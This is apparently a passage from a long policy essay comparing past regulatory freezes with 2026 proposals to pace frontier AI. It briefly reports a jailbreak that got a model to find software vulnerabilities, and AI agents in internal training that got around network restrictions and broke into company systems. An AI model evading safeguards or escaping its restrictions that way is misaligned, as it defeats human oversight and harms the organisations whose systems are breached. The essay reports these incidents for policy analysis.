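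According to *A Brief History of Mobile Communications*, the Bell System asked for 40 megahertz of spectrum for an urban mobile system in 1947. The FCC refused, preferring to keep spectrum for services it did not consider conveniences or luxuries, according to an excerpt on Slashdot from the economist Thomas Hazlett's work. The 1952 television plan made the problem worse by giving television channels up to 83. The top fourteen stood almost empty for years while the FCC held them for future stations, and much of the first cellular spectrum eventually came from them.

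#### Regulation or immature technology

Hazlett argued, in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, that the delay was bureaucratic. But a cellular network must pass each call from cell to cell as the caller drives, without cutting it off. Nobody could have built such a network for thousands of customers in 1947, when telephone exchanges were electromechanical and the transistor had only just appeared. The Christian Science Monitor's 1981 report *Really portable telephones* credits computerised switches with making the system feasible. According to *The Early History of Cellular Telephone*, some people inside Bell Labs still doubted that it would work when the FCC asked for proposals around 1970, partly because the whole idea rested on the work of three very young engineers.

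Companies seldom develop equipment for frequencies they may never get, which supports Hazlett's argument. Assigning the frequencies earlier might have speeded up the development of switches and radios, but it could not have produced cheap microprocessors, which Intel and others began selling in the early 1970s. The most plausible date for an American service without regulatory delay is therefore between 1973 and 1979. Bell's trial network in Chicago was working by 1978 and had about 2,000 customers in 1981, with ten transmitters covering 2,000 square miles. Japan opened a commercial network in Tokyo in 1979, and the Nordic countries followed in 1981. The first American commercial call was made in Chicago on 13 October 1983, according to Gregson's *Cellular licenses*. Regulation therefore accounts for four to ten of the 36 years that passed after Bell's request. Hausman (1997) tried to estimate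 the cost of the delay.

#### What took so long in the 1970s

By then the commission mostly argued about who should get the frequencies. Motorola and other makers of mobile radio opposed giving telephone companies a large block because they wanted the spectrum for their own systems, which let dispatchers talk to fleets of taxis or delivery trucks. The commission also feared that AT&T would extend its telephone monopoly. In 1974 the commission planned to let only telephone companies run cellular networks, but it later chose two licences per city, one of them for a competitor. It also required AT&T to run cellular service through a separate subsidiary with its own accounts, officers and switching equipment, according to the papers of FCC commissioner James Quello.

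AT&T had spent years obstructing MCI and the makers of independent modems, so the commission had good grounds for these conditions. Customers got a choice of two networks, but they could have had a single network years earlier. The commission then took about seven more years to issue all the licences. Davis, in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services*, attributed the delay of more than a decade between the first proposals and the start of service to legal, regulatory and competitive pressures.

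### Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976

In 1974 biologists stopped some of their own experiments without an order from any regulator. They had learned to make recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from two sources, and to have bacteria copy it. Some scientists feared that bacteria carrying genes for cancer or drug resistance might escape from a laboratory. John Morrow and his colleagues had used the method to put frog genes into bacteria. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) traces both the safety fears and the commercial interest to that experiment.

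In April 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg gathered seven scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, including James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. In an open letter published in *Science* on 26 July, they asked colleagues to put off experiments that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that inserted DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The halt would last until an international conference had assessed the hazards and scientists had worked out how to contain them. Many protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was the first in the history of science and "was universally observed".

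#### Why the halt held

The scientists who called for the halt were among those best able to do the experiments. Berg had already put off a plan to insert DNA from a monkey tumour virus into bacteria, so others did not suspect him of trying to hold them back while he went ahead. Only a few laboratories had the skill, and their leaders knew one another.

The way scientists earn their reputations also helped. Biologists get credit by publishing, so anyone who did a forbidden experiment would have had to either hide the result, which made it nearly worthless, or publish proof of having broken the halt. An AI company, by contrast, can benefit from a secretly trained model by using it in its own research. Biologists in 1974 also had little money at stake. Herbert Boyer, one of the pioneers of the method, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, after the halt had ended.

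Scientists who obeyed the halt lost a few months on two kinds of experiment and could continue their other work. Many would have found it harder to wait five years, or to wait without knowing when the conference would take place. Their compliance is therefore weak evidence that they would have obeyed a long halt.

#### The conditions for starting again

About 150 scientists from many countries, along with several lawyers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. The general halt had by then lasted seven months. The participants agreed that most of the work could resume if each laboratory matched its precautions to the risk of the experiment, as California Curated's *The 1975 Asilomar Conference, Where Scientists Decided to Police Genetic Engineering* describes. Ordinary good practice was enough for low-risk work. Riskier work needed sealed cabinets or special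 rooms, and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous disease organisms.

Sixteen months later, in June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main agency for funding medical research, turned these principles into formal guidelines. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia describes the guidelines as the conference's main result. Laboratories that ignored them could lose their grants, so compliance was no longer purely voluntary. The guidelines did not bind companies working without federal money, although many promised to comply.

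After Asilomar, laboratories could resume work as soon as they met the conditions, but one condition delayed riskier experiments. These required a strain of bacteria so weakened that no more than about one in 100 million could pass on the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. No such strain existed in February 1975, and the microbiologist Roy Curtiss needed more than a year to engineer one.

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, alarmed by Harvard's plan for a high-containment laboratory, asked for another halt to the riskier work, for three months. It extended the halt while a panel of residents studied the question, then allowed the research in February 1977 under slightly stricter rules than the NIH's. The halt lasted about seven months instead of three, but the panel had only one question to answer and nobody in the city profited from the delay. The NIH gradually relaxed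 its guidelines over the following years, as experiments found no sign of the feared hazards.

### Supersonic flight over land, since 1973

An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave that people on the ground hear as a sonic boom. In the 1960s, booms from military planes shattered windows and broke dishes, according to *FAA Takes First Step to Scrap the Ban on Supersonic Flights* (Novak, 2026). In 1964 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sent jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for six months to see whether residents would get used to the booms, and thousands complained.

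In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States. According to *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the agency acknowledged at the time that the rule could change. But the rule limited speed and made no exception for aircraft below a given noise level, so an engineer who designed a quieter aircraft still could not sell it for supersonic flights between New York and Los Angeles.

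The ban removed most of the American market for supersonic aircraft but left research legal, since developers could still test aircraft under special permits. The FAA updated the application process in 2021 and granted a permit to the aircraft company Hermeus (*Petition for Authorization To Exceed Mach 1*, 2026).

#### How much the ban held back

The Anglo-French Concorde, the only supersonic airliner to fly with airlines for long, entered service in 1976 and mostly flew across the Atlantic until it retired in 2003. It burned several times as much fuel per passenger as an ordinary jet, so airlines might not have bought many more even if they could have flown it across America. Nobody can therefore say how much of the 53 years was a real delay. The ban would have mattered more to a new company in the 2010s that had better engines and needed to persuade investors.

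Few Americans had a financial reason to fight the rule. Congress had stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and the ban hurt a foreign aircraft. With the home market closed, no American company had a supersonic airliner to sell, so there was no manufacturer to press the FAA to reconsider. People under the flight paths had less noise, and the makers of slower airliners avoided a competitor, though there is little evidence that those manufacturers kept the rule in place.

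#### The 2025 order and the proposed rule

In June 2025 President Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land and set standards based on noise. The FAA missed the order's deadline of 3 December 2025 and announced a proposed rule on 30 June 2026 (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Announces Supersonic Flight Is Coming*, 2026). The proposal, *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), would replace the ban with a limit on the boom that reaches the ground. Operators would have to show, "through measurement, modeling, or other methods", that the boom's pressure at the surface stays at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot (Holland & Knight, 2026). Concorde's boom measured about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly 18 times the proposed limit.

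The proposal relies partly on a technique called Mach cutoff. Sound travels at about 295 metres a second in the cold air at cruising height and about 340 metres a second in the warmer air near the ground, and this difference bends the shock wave upward. If the aircraft's ground speed is lower than the speed of sound near the ground, the boom turns back before reaching the ground. In still air the limit is 340 ÷ 295, or about Mach 1.15. That is about 35% faster than an ordinary airliner, which cruises at about Mach 0.85, but little more than half Concorde's speed.

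The FAA called its 1973 ban on overland supersonic flight outdated and unnecessary, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *FAA Proposes to End Ban on Overland Supersonic Flights* (2026). The physics of Mach cutoff, in which a sonic boom bends upward before reaching the ground, has not changed since 1973. But forecasts of winds and temperatures have improved, and so have the avionics that let a pilot hold the right speed and height. In early 2025 the start-up Boom Supersonic flew a test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground.

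The public could comment on the proposal until 17 August 2026. The ban stays in force until the FAA adopts a final rule, which it does not appear to have done. The agency must still write noise standards for take-off and landing, due by June 2027 under the 2025 order. Congress is also working to lift the ban. The House passed a bill in March 2026 that would require a final noise rule by 1 April 2027, according to AVweb's *House Moves to Bring Back Civil Overland Supersonic Flight*, and the Senate's version has cleared committee.

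### Why some freezes outlast their reasons

| Freeze | Reason given | Planned length | Actual length | Who gained | What lifted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Television licences | Interference between stations | 6–9 months | 42 months | The first 108 stations, NBC and CBS | A new channel table that spared existing stations |
| Cellular telephones | Better uses for the spectrum, then fear of an AT&T monopoly | None | 36 years from request to service, 4–10 of them due to regulation | Makers of dispatch radios | An agreed plan for two licences per city |
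| Recombinant DNA | Unknown danger from new organisms | Until an international conference | 7 months | No company | Precautions matched to the risk |
| Supersonic flight over land | Damage and noise from booms | None | 53 years so far | People under flight paths, makers of slower airliners | Still in force, with a noise limit proposed |

#### Restart conditions

A restart condition is a test, fixed when a freeze begins, for deciding when work may resume. To be useful, it must also specify who applies the test. Berg and his colleagues had a rough version from the start because they tied their halt to a conference, which gave scientists a date by which to settle the details. The FCC's task was to repair its channel table, but nothing stopped it from adding others. If it had promised in 1948 to lift the freeze once it had corrected the distances between stations, it could have left colour to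 a separate inquiry.

An expiry date is simpler than a test, and officials have to defend each extension in public. But with an expiry date, the FCC might have had to license stations in the wrong places, and a station with an audience is hard to move. If a technology is dangerous, automatic expiry could let work restart before anyone has solved the problem. Letting officials renew the freeze reduces that risk, but renewal can become a habit, as Cambridge's extension suggests on a small scale.

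The tests proposed for AI vary. Alaga and Schuett's plan for coordinated pauses would set safety thresholds in advance, which is close to the 1976 guidelines. The October 2025 statement on superintelligence asks for broad scientific agreement that the work would be safe and for strong public support. Those conditions are demanding, and the signatories did not name a body to decide when they had been met. People who want AI development to stop for a very long time may prefer such terms, but a government that promised a temporary freeze on them could not tell companies what they had to do to end it.

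#### Interests that form around a freeze

The FCC froze television licences for a technical reason, but within a year or two the freeze was worth a great deal of money to the owners of the first 108 stations, who had done nothing to bring it about. They could prolong it without lobbying, by raising objections and letting the hearings run, while the 400 applicants who wanted a quick end were competing with one another for the same channels. If a government froze new AI models, companies with models already on sale would be in the same position, keeping their customers while newcomers waited. Limiting what those companies could earn from their old models would give them less reason to prolong the freeze, but they would fight it harder at the start.

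The supersonic ban, by contrast, lasted because so few people had a stake in ending it. Boom Supersonic changed that. According to AviationPros' *Boom Supersonic Friendly US Senate Bill Advances to Floor Debate*, the company is eligible for at least $116 million in state and local incentives and has built its factory in North Carolina, the home state of the bill's sponsor, Senator Ted Budd.

#### Foreign competition

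Budd also wants America "to defeat China" in the race to build the next supersonic aircraft, although no Chinese supersonic airliner is flying. In the 1970s foreign competition, if anything, made the ban easier to keep, because the ban mostly hurt a British and French aircraft. During the television freeze the United States had more than six times as many sets as the rest of the world combined, so the FCC had no foreign lead to worry about. Japan and the Nordic countries overtook America in cellular service, but the FCC had begun planning its licences years before, and there is little evidence that their success hurried the agency.

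Biologists dealt with foreign competition by including their competitors in the pause. Berg's letter addressed scientists everywhere, and people from many countries met at Asilomar, so American laboratories could wait without British ones going ahead. British officials were drawing up their own rules at the same time. American politicians took half a century to cite a foreign rival as an argument against the supersonic ban. With Chinese AI developers so close behind, they could use that argument against an AI freeze from its first day.

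## Government brakes on frontier AI

American developers need no licence to train an AI model, but in June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off customers' access to two finished Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Mythos 5, the company's strongest cybersecurity model, was available only to selected organisations. Fable 5, released earlier that week, gave the general public some of Mythos 5's abilities.

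### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Researchers at Amazon found that certain prompts got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. After the government learned of this, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, ordered Anthropic on Friday 12 June to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals. Telecomlive's *As US bans Fable 5 and Mythos 5* reports that the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that Anthropic immediately began disabling the models. The company disagreed with the decision and said the concerns amounted to a limited jailbreak, meaning a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards.

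Most export controls apply to things that leave the country, but the law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as a "deemed export". The ban therefore covered foreigners living in the country, including Anthropic's foreign employees (Moon, 2026, *US Government Allows Anthropic To Redeploy Its Mythos And Fable AI Models*). AI companies don't usually know their customers' citizenship, so the quickest way to obey was to switch the models off for everyone.

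On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, but its letter didn't mention Fable 5, according to Fortune (2026). Mythos 5, the more dangerous model, came back first because Anthropic could vet its users. Four days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model. The standoff lasted 18 days, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, while Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved organisations, according to ICT Business' *US Lifts Export Controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 AI Models*.

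*Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (Miller, 2026) reported that the department lifted the restrictions after reviewing the national security concerns. *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (Kanchwala) describes how Anthropic had also added a new classifier to block attempts to obtain working exploits. So the restriction quickly got a safety improvement out of the company. But officials had published no test that the models had to pass, and other developers couldn't tell from the episode what would get their own models suspended.

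The order left Anthropic free to train new models, so it could have slowed research only by keeping foreign staff from using the company's best models. If every researcher had lost Mythos 5 for the full 18 days, and it made research 5% faster than the model before it, the earlier formula for a late model would give a delay of less than a day to Anthropic's later milestones. The delay would have been nine days if Mythos 5 had doubled the speed of research.

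#### GPT-5.6

OpenAI faced a similar restriction soon afterwards. Officials decided that its new model, GPT-5.6, had capabilities like those that had led to the order against Anthropic. Nolan reported that OpenAI then had to delay the full rollout and split the model into tiers with restricted access. The legal basis is less clear here, because Nolan names no order or statute. An informal request might have been enough, since the administration had just shown that it could restrict a company's best products. The delay was short for at least one version, GPT-5.6 Sol, which was out by late July, less than seven weeks after the order against Anthropic. Nolan doesn't say when, or whether, officials lifted the remaining limits.

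Neither restriction applied inside AI labs, where that summer's worst incident began. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI, reports that between May and July agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. The two models that broke into Hugging Face were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Officials could influence who bought GPT-5.6, but not how OpenAI used it or its successors internally.

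### What American rules require

Three states have passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers, and the White House has a voluntary agreement with six companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the New York law, and *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois audits.

| Rule | Status | What developers must do | Can officials stop a model? |
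|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Used in June 2026 | Get a licence before giving foreign nationals access | Yes, but they can't stop its training |
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
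| Illinois, SB 315 | From the start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Signed 29 September 2026 | Voluntary controls, audits and board oversight | No |

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission order a developer to withdraw a general-purpose model from the European market, but the Commission can't stop anyone from training one elsewhere.

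California's disclosure law can still affect a company's pace indirectly, because it requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework says that if a model reaches a risk level it calls "critical", the company will pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts thought the Hugging Face break-in might have crossed that line, which OpenAI has not confirmed. If it did, California could in principle fine OpenAI for continuing development. But OpenAI can revise its framework, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company at the law's $500 million threshold for large developers.

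The reporting rules have gaps too. Rosenbacke and colleagues write that OpenAI's engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand what it meant until an audit in July. A deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have produced a report before then. California's law also defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and Kaplan wrote in December that Anthropic had used fewer for most of the Claude models it released in 2026.

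#### The White House accord

President Trump signed the accord with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists its four layers of control. Each company monitors its models during training and use, including for unintended hacking. An internal team checks that the monitoring works, and an outside auditor checks it again. An independent board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems they identify.

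Unlike the export order, the accord covers training as well as release. But it adds no legal requirements, and none of its four layers can stop a company that ignores it. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the firms should police themselves. Amodei, who signed it for Anthropic, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already accepting responsibility. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

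The administration has so far pushed the other way on legislation. AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), an entry in a database of AI policy documents, describes a proposal that would override state AI laws and create no new regulatory bodies. Congress hasn't enacted it. Democrats won both houses in November and will take control in January, but any bill would still need either Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

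### Amodei's five principles

Amodei has asked for stronger government powers than any of these rules grant. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he argued that AI had advanced faster than the political system could keep up with. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, he wanted the government to test frontier models as rigorously as it tests cars, aircraft and drugs, and to block or reverse the release of those that failed. That same month, the Commerce Department suspended two of his company's models by letter.

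His November essay asks for five things in law:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a new frontier model each time they began training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as help with biological weapons or loss of control.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to host outside evaluators, as Anthropic now does, to check that its safety practices work as described.
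- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to build its successors.
- **Pacing the frontier.** A qualified agency would hold back models that reached set levels of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block internal training and use as well as releases. Parekh (2026), in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*, calls this "something close to a license to train". Amodei wants the agency to follow a defined procedure to prevent "arbitrary, secretive" decisions, and he may well have had the June order in mind. Lifland supports the power to block but doubts that any procedure could avoid disputed judgements, because nobody yet knows how to measure these risks well. He would still trust the government's judgement over that of companies assessing their own products.

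Amodei wants the federal law mainly to set minimum standards that states can add to. In 2025 he publicly opposed an attempt to override state AI laws without replacing them with a federal one. He also says that complying with the rules should not protect companies from lawsuits, which would leave the courts as a further check.

#### What a waiting period would delay

Of the proposals, the speed limit most directly targets AI models' growing role in AI research. It would impose an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could lengthen substantially. Anthropic's voluntary wait is 14 days.

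Lifland's median estimates are that the legal version would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The ranges are wide, and Lifland makes the generous assumption that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

White-collar automation is delayed longer than the automation of AI research because AI progress would be faster by then, so using a model a few months old would be a bigger handicap. If companies need 300 days of research to automate AI research fully, and working with older models makes it take 20% longer, they reach that milestone 60 days late. Suppose white-collar automation would then take only 60 more days because AI models are doing the work, but models that are 75 days out of date work at half speed. That stage takes 120 days, so white-collar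 automation arrives 120 days late in all.

A delay of that size is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. Lifland recommends a longer wait. The rule would also be hard to enforce between companies, because if Anthropic sold a new model during its wait, a competitor's researchers could use it in their own work, and only evaluators inside the competitor could detect that. To prevent this, the rule would have to bind customers as well as developers, or stop sales to other AI companies until the wait was over.

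### Pacing by safety tests or by compute

In September Amodei had suggested two ways to slow frontier AI. Regulators could cap the compute that companies use for research on more capable models, or they could block models that became too capable before they were safe enough. By November he preferred the second, because it rewards safety work by letting companies with excellent safeguards move ahead. A cap would slow careful and careless companies by the same amount. Parekh points out that a compute cap would directly cut demand for Nvidia's chips, while capability thresholds would not. That makes thresholds easier to pass into law, but it doesn't show that they would work better.

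The AI Futures Project, Lifland's group, prefers the cap on research compute. Its main objection to thresholds is that they depend on safety tests that don't yet work. If tests miss some dangers, the chance of a miss grows over successive models. For example, if companies build four dangerous models in a row and testers have a 90% chance of catching each, there is about a one-in-three chance (1 − 0.9⁴) that at least one gets through. A UN scientific panel, whose findings Rosenbacke and colleagues summarise, has warned that today's safeguards may fail once AI systems can understand them and plan around them. The tests would then become less reliable just as the models became more dangerous.

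Inspectors can count chips without judging whether a model is dangerous. But a cap wouldn't stop any of the four dangerous models in the example. It would only space them out, which helps if safety researchers use the extra time well. The two approaches fail in different ways, so regulators could reasonably use both, with a cap that slows everyone and tests that can stop a particular model.

### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

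In *Technology Speed Limits*, the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) make a theoretical case for a cap that officials adjust as they learn. In their model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology, which could mean developing it further or deploying it more widely. Nobody knows at the start whether the technology is beneficial or harmful, and the company can't undo an increase in scale.

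The company and the regulator can learn by doing, because some effects appear only at a larger scale, and by waiting, because some side effects take time to appear at any scale. Learning by doing risks irreversibly spreading something harmful, while waiting delays the benefits. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator uses what it has learned so far to cap the scale the company may reach in each period. The company may never exceed the cap and pays nothing for staying at or below it.

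For example, suppose a company can run a technology at scale 0, 1 or 2. The technology has a 70% chance of being safe, in which case society gains 10 a year for each unit of scale. Otherwise, society loses 20 a year for each unit. Running it at scale 1 or 2 for a year reveals whether it is safe.

If the company goes straight to scale 2, society can expect to gain 2 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20) = 2 a year, or 4 over two years. If it holds at scale 1 for the first year, the expected gain that year is 1. In the second year, it moves to scale 2 if the technology proved safe and stays at scale 1 if it didn't. The expected gain in the second year is then 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 20 = 8, which brings the total for the slower path to 9.

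The company might prefer to rush. If it gets all the gains but bears only half the harm, it expects 16 from going straight to scale 2 and 15 from the slower path. The regulator should therefore cap the scale at 1 in the first year and raise the cap to 2 only if no harm appears that year. If waiting alone would reveal the danger, the best cap for the first year would be 0. Society would then gain nothing that year and expect 0.7 × 20 = 14 in the second.

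Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the best such cap gives society the highest guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the company privately learns or exactly how much it cares about harm. The company in their model is less cautious than society, so if it chooses to stay below the cap, it must have private bad news, and society benefits from its caution. In the example, a company whose private tests revealed the danger early would not run the technology at all, and a cap allows that. But if the private tests showed that the technology was safe, the cap would still hold the company at scale 1 for a year, and society would lose 10.

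Their other main result is that, when there are only finitely many possible scales, the adaptive limit is the only policy that provides this guarantee and that a regulator would never have reason to abandon partway through. Under other policies, a company might speed up or stall to influence the next rule.

The proof assumes a single company that knows at least as much as the regulator, so it leaves out competitors at home and abroad. It also assumes the regulator can measure the scale and enforce the cap perfectly, but people still disagree about whether AI's scale should be measured by compute, capability or the number of users. Finally, it assumes the regulator acts only for society, whereas during the television freeze the stations that profited from the delay had a strong incentive to prolong it. The result supports an adjustable cap, but it doesn't show whether AI's cap should be tight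 or loose.

The result also extends to cases where safety research can make a harmful technology safe over time, but where doing so is harder at larger scales. The best policy is still an adaptive cap, and there is a further reason to wait. This version is closest to Amodei's argument that pacing would give safety work time to catch up.

### Who should set the pace

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's November essay. The proposal calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that, under the proposal, AI laboratories would agree on the limits and would need proven safeguards before each increase in capability. OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused training of its most capable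 models in September.

The OpenAI plan resembles an adaptive speed limit, but nobody would enforce it. Parekh notes that it gives the government no role and contains no waiting period. OpenAI had said in June that democratic governments, not companies, must set the rules. Without government rules, the limits would depend on the companies trusting one another, and an agreement among competitors to hold back products would raise antitrust problems.

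Some critics don't want the companies to shape the rules at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that his proposals all benefit Anthropic and that he would revise them if they got in its way. Karpf's best argument concerns embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to accept them and can impose heavy fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. If they earned a fifth as much as the engineers beside them, he argues, they would eventually apply for jobs at the company. If AI companies or their investors paid them well, they would resemble Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the accounting fraud at Enron.

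When Karpf wrote in September, Anthropic had made a voluntary commitment and was asking governments to require the same of other companies. Amodei's November principles would legally require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators, which answers part of Karpf's objection. The principles would still need to specify who employs the evaluators and whether an evaluator's finding could halt a training run.

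Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on that last power. They write that at most laboratories an outsider can ask questions, warn and publish, but can't stop anything. They define control as the ability of identifiable people to detect a serious problem, challenge a decision and stop it while stopping still helps. Their first step, which a single company could take alone, is to publish who has the authority to stop a model and whether anyone has ever used or tested that authority. A contract giving an outsider the power to stop work would come later, followed by a law. They argue that banking supervision developed in a similar order, starting as an agreement among the banks before statute made it binding. That history suggests that voluntary supervision can become binding, though Karpf is right that supervision without legal force is weak.

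### China and an international agreement

A law that slowed only American companies would use up their lead over Chinese developers. In September Amodei proposed that democratic countries first coordinate among themselves, then seek agreements with authoritarian governments as far as verification allows, while keeping export controls on chips. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he considers the stronger forms of global agreement unlikely. In November he wrote that pausing AI was infeasible and undesirable.

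Lifland disagrees with him about the time needed and the order of steps. Lifland expects the slowdown needed to outlast America's lead, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. Under his plan, if China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume at the slowest pace that kept them ahead.

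Pausing first is a bet that diplomats can reach an agreement quickly. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 1987 treaty that let American and Soviet inspectors visit each other's missile sites, which shows that rivals can accept intrusive checks. But negotiations for that treaty had begun in 1981. With an American lead of 6 to 12 months, negotiators would have to reach an agreement several times faster, or the pause would use up much of the lead that Lifland's fallback depends on.

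After Xi Jinping's state visit in September, the White House announced steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, and Amodei welcomed these steps. Within days, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). A hotline could help both governments respond to an accident, but it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

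On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham made a broader proposal, calling on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026). Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies that includes the United States and China, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

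Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, but none of the four subjects is a limit on the speed of AI development. The independent checks could still provide some of the verification a later agreement on pace would need. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, so Britain has yet to propose binding limits on its own developers.

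## What happened when a delay ended

When a pause in AI training ends, developers may catch up by using the overhang, the potential that built up during the pause. If chips keep improving while training larger models is banned, a developer could use several years of chip improvements as soon as the ban ends.

Suppose a technology stands at 100 on some scale and improves by 10 points a year. Officials halt it for five years, and builders then improve it by 20 points a year until it is back on its old trend, at 200 in year 10. How much time the halt gains depends on the level people are worried about:

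| Level | Year reached without a halt | Year reached with a five-year halt | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 1 | 5.5 | 4.5 |
| 150 | 5 | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 180 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A technology can improve through its own design or through its inputs, as a car does when it gets a better engine. If the halt stops only the finished product, its inputs keep improving, and the faster growth comes from builders resuming with better ones. If the halt stops the inputs from improving too, builders resume at 10 points a year and reach every level five years late.

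### The search for past cases

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger looked for this pattern in other technologies. He used the Performance Curve Database, whose 135 entries mostly track a product's cost and the quantity made. He also used 21 case studies AI Impacts had compiled, mostly of record performances. He searched several hundred graphs for steady growth, a pause and then a rapid return to the old trend. When he found something similar, he checked whether an outside event had caused the pause.

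Only one imposed pause was followed by faster growth. The land speed record rose steadily until 1939, when the war moved industry to other work. It made no significant progress again until 1963, then rose very fast for two years. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958.

This is weak evidence for overhang. The record did not quite return to the trend Heninger had extended from the years 1920 to 1940, and then progress stopped again. For most of the 24 years, no war or rule kept drivers from trying to break the record. Heninger adds that few people put much money into it, and that someone might have built a jet car sooner if the record had mattered more.

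The graph of optical cable performance looked the most like overhang, but the technology itself caused that pause. Most new generations of cable needed one major change, but the fourth needed three at once. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed as each design neared its limits and sped up with the next. Neither case shows what happens when a government lifts a ban.

The United States banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933. Heninger could not find comparable production costs from before and after the ban, but Americans drank less after it than before, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

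Heninger's short answer to the question in his title was no. The data are too thin to justify that much confidence, because many of the series had no clear trend to return to and he doesn't say how many included an imposed pause. If half of all such pauses were followed by catch-up and the data included only three, he would have had a one-in-eight chance of finding no examples of it.

#### Objections from readers

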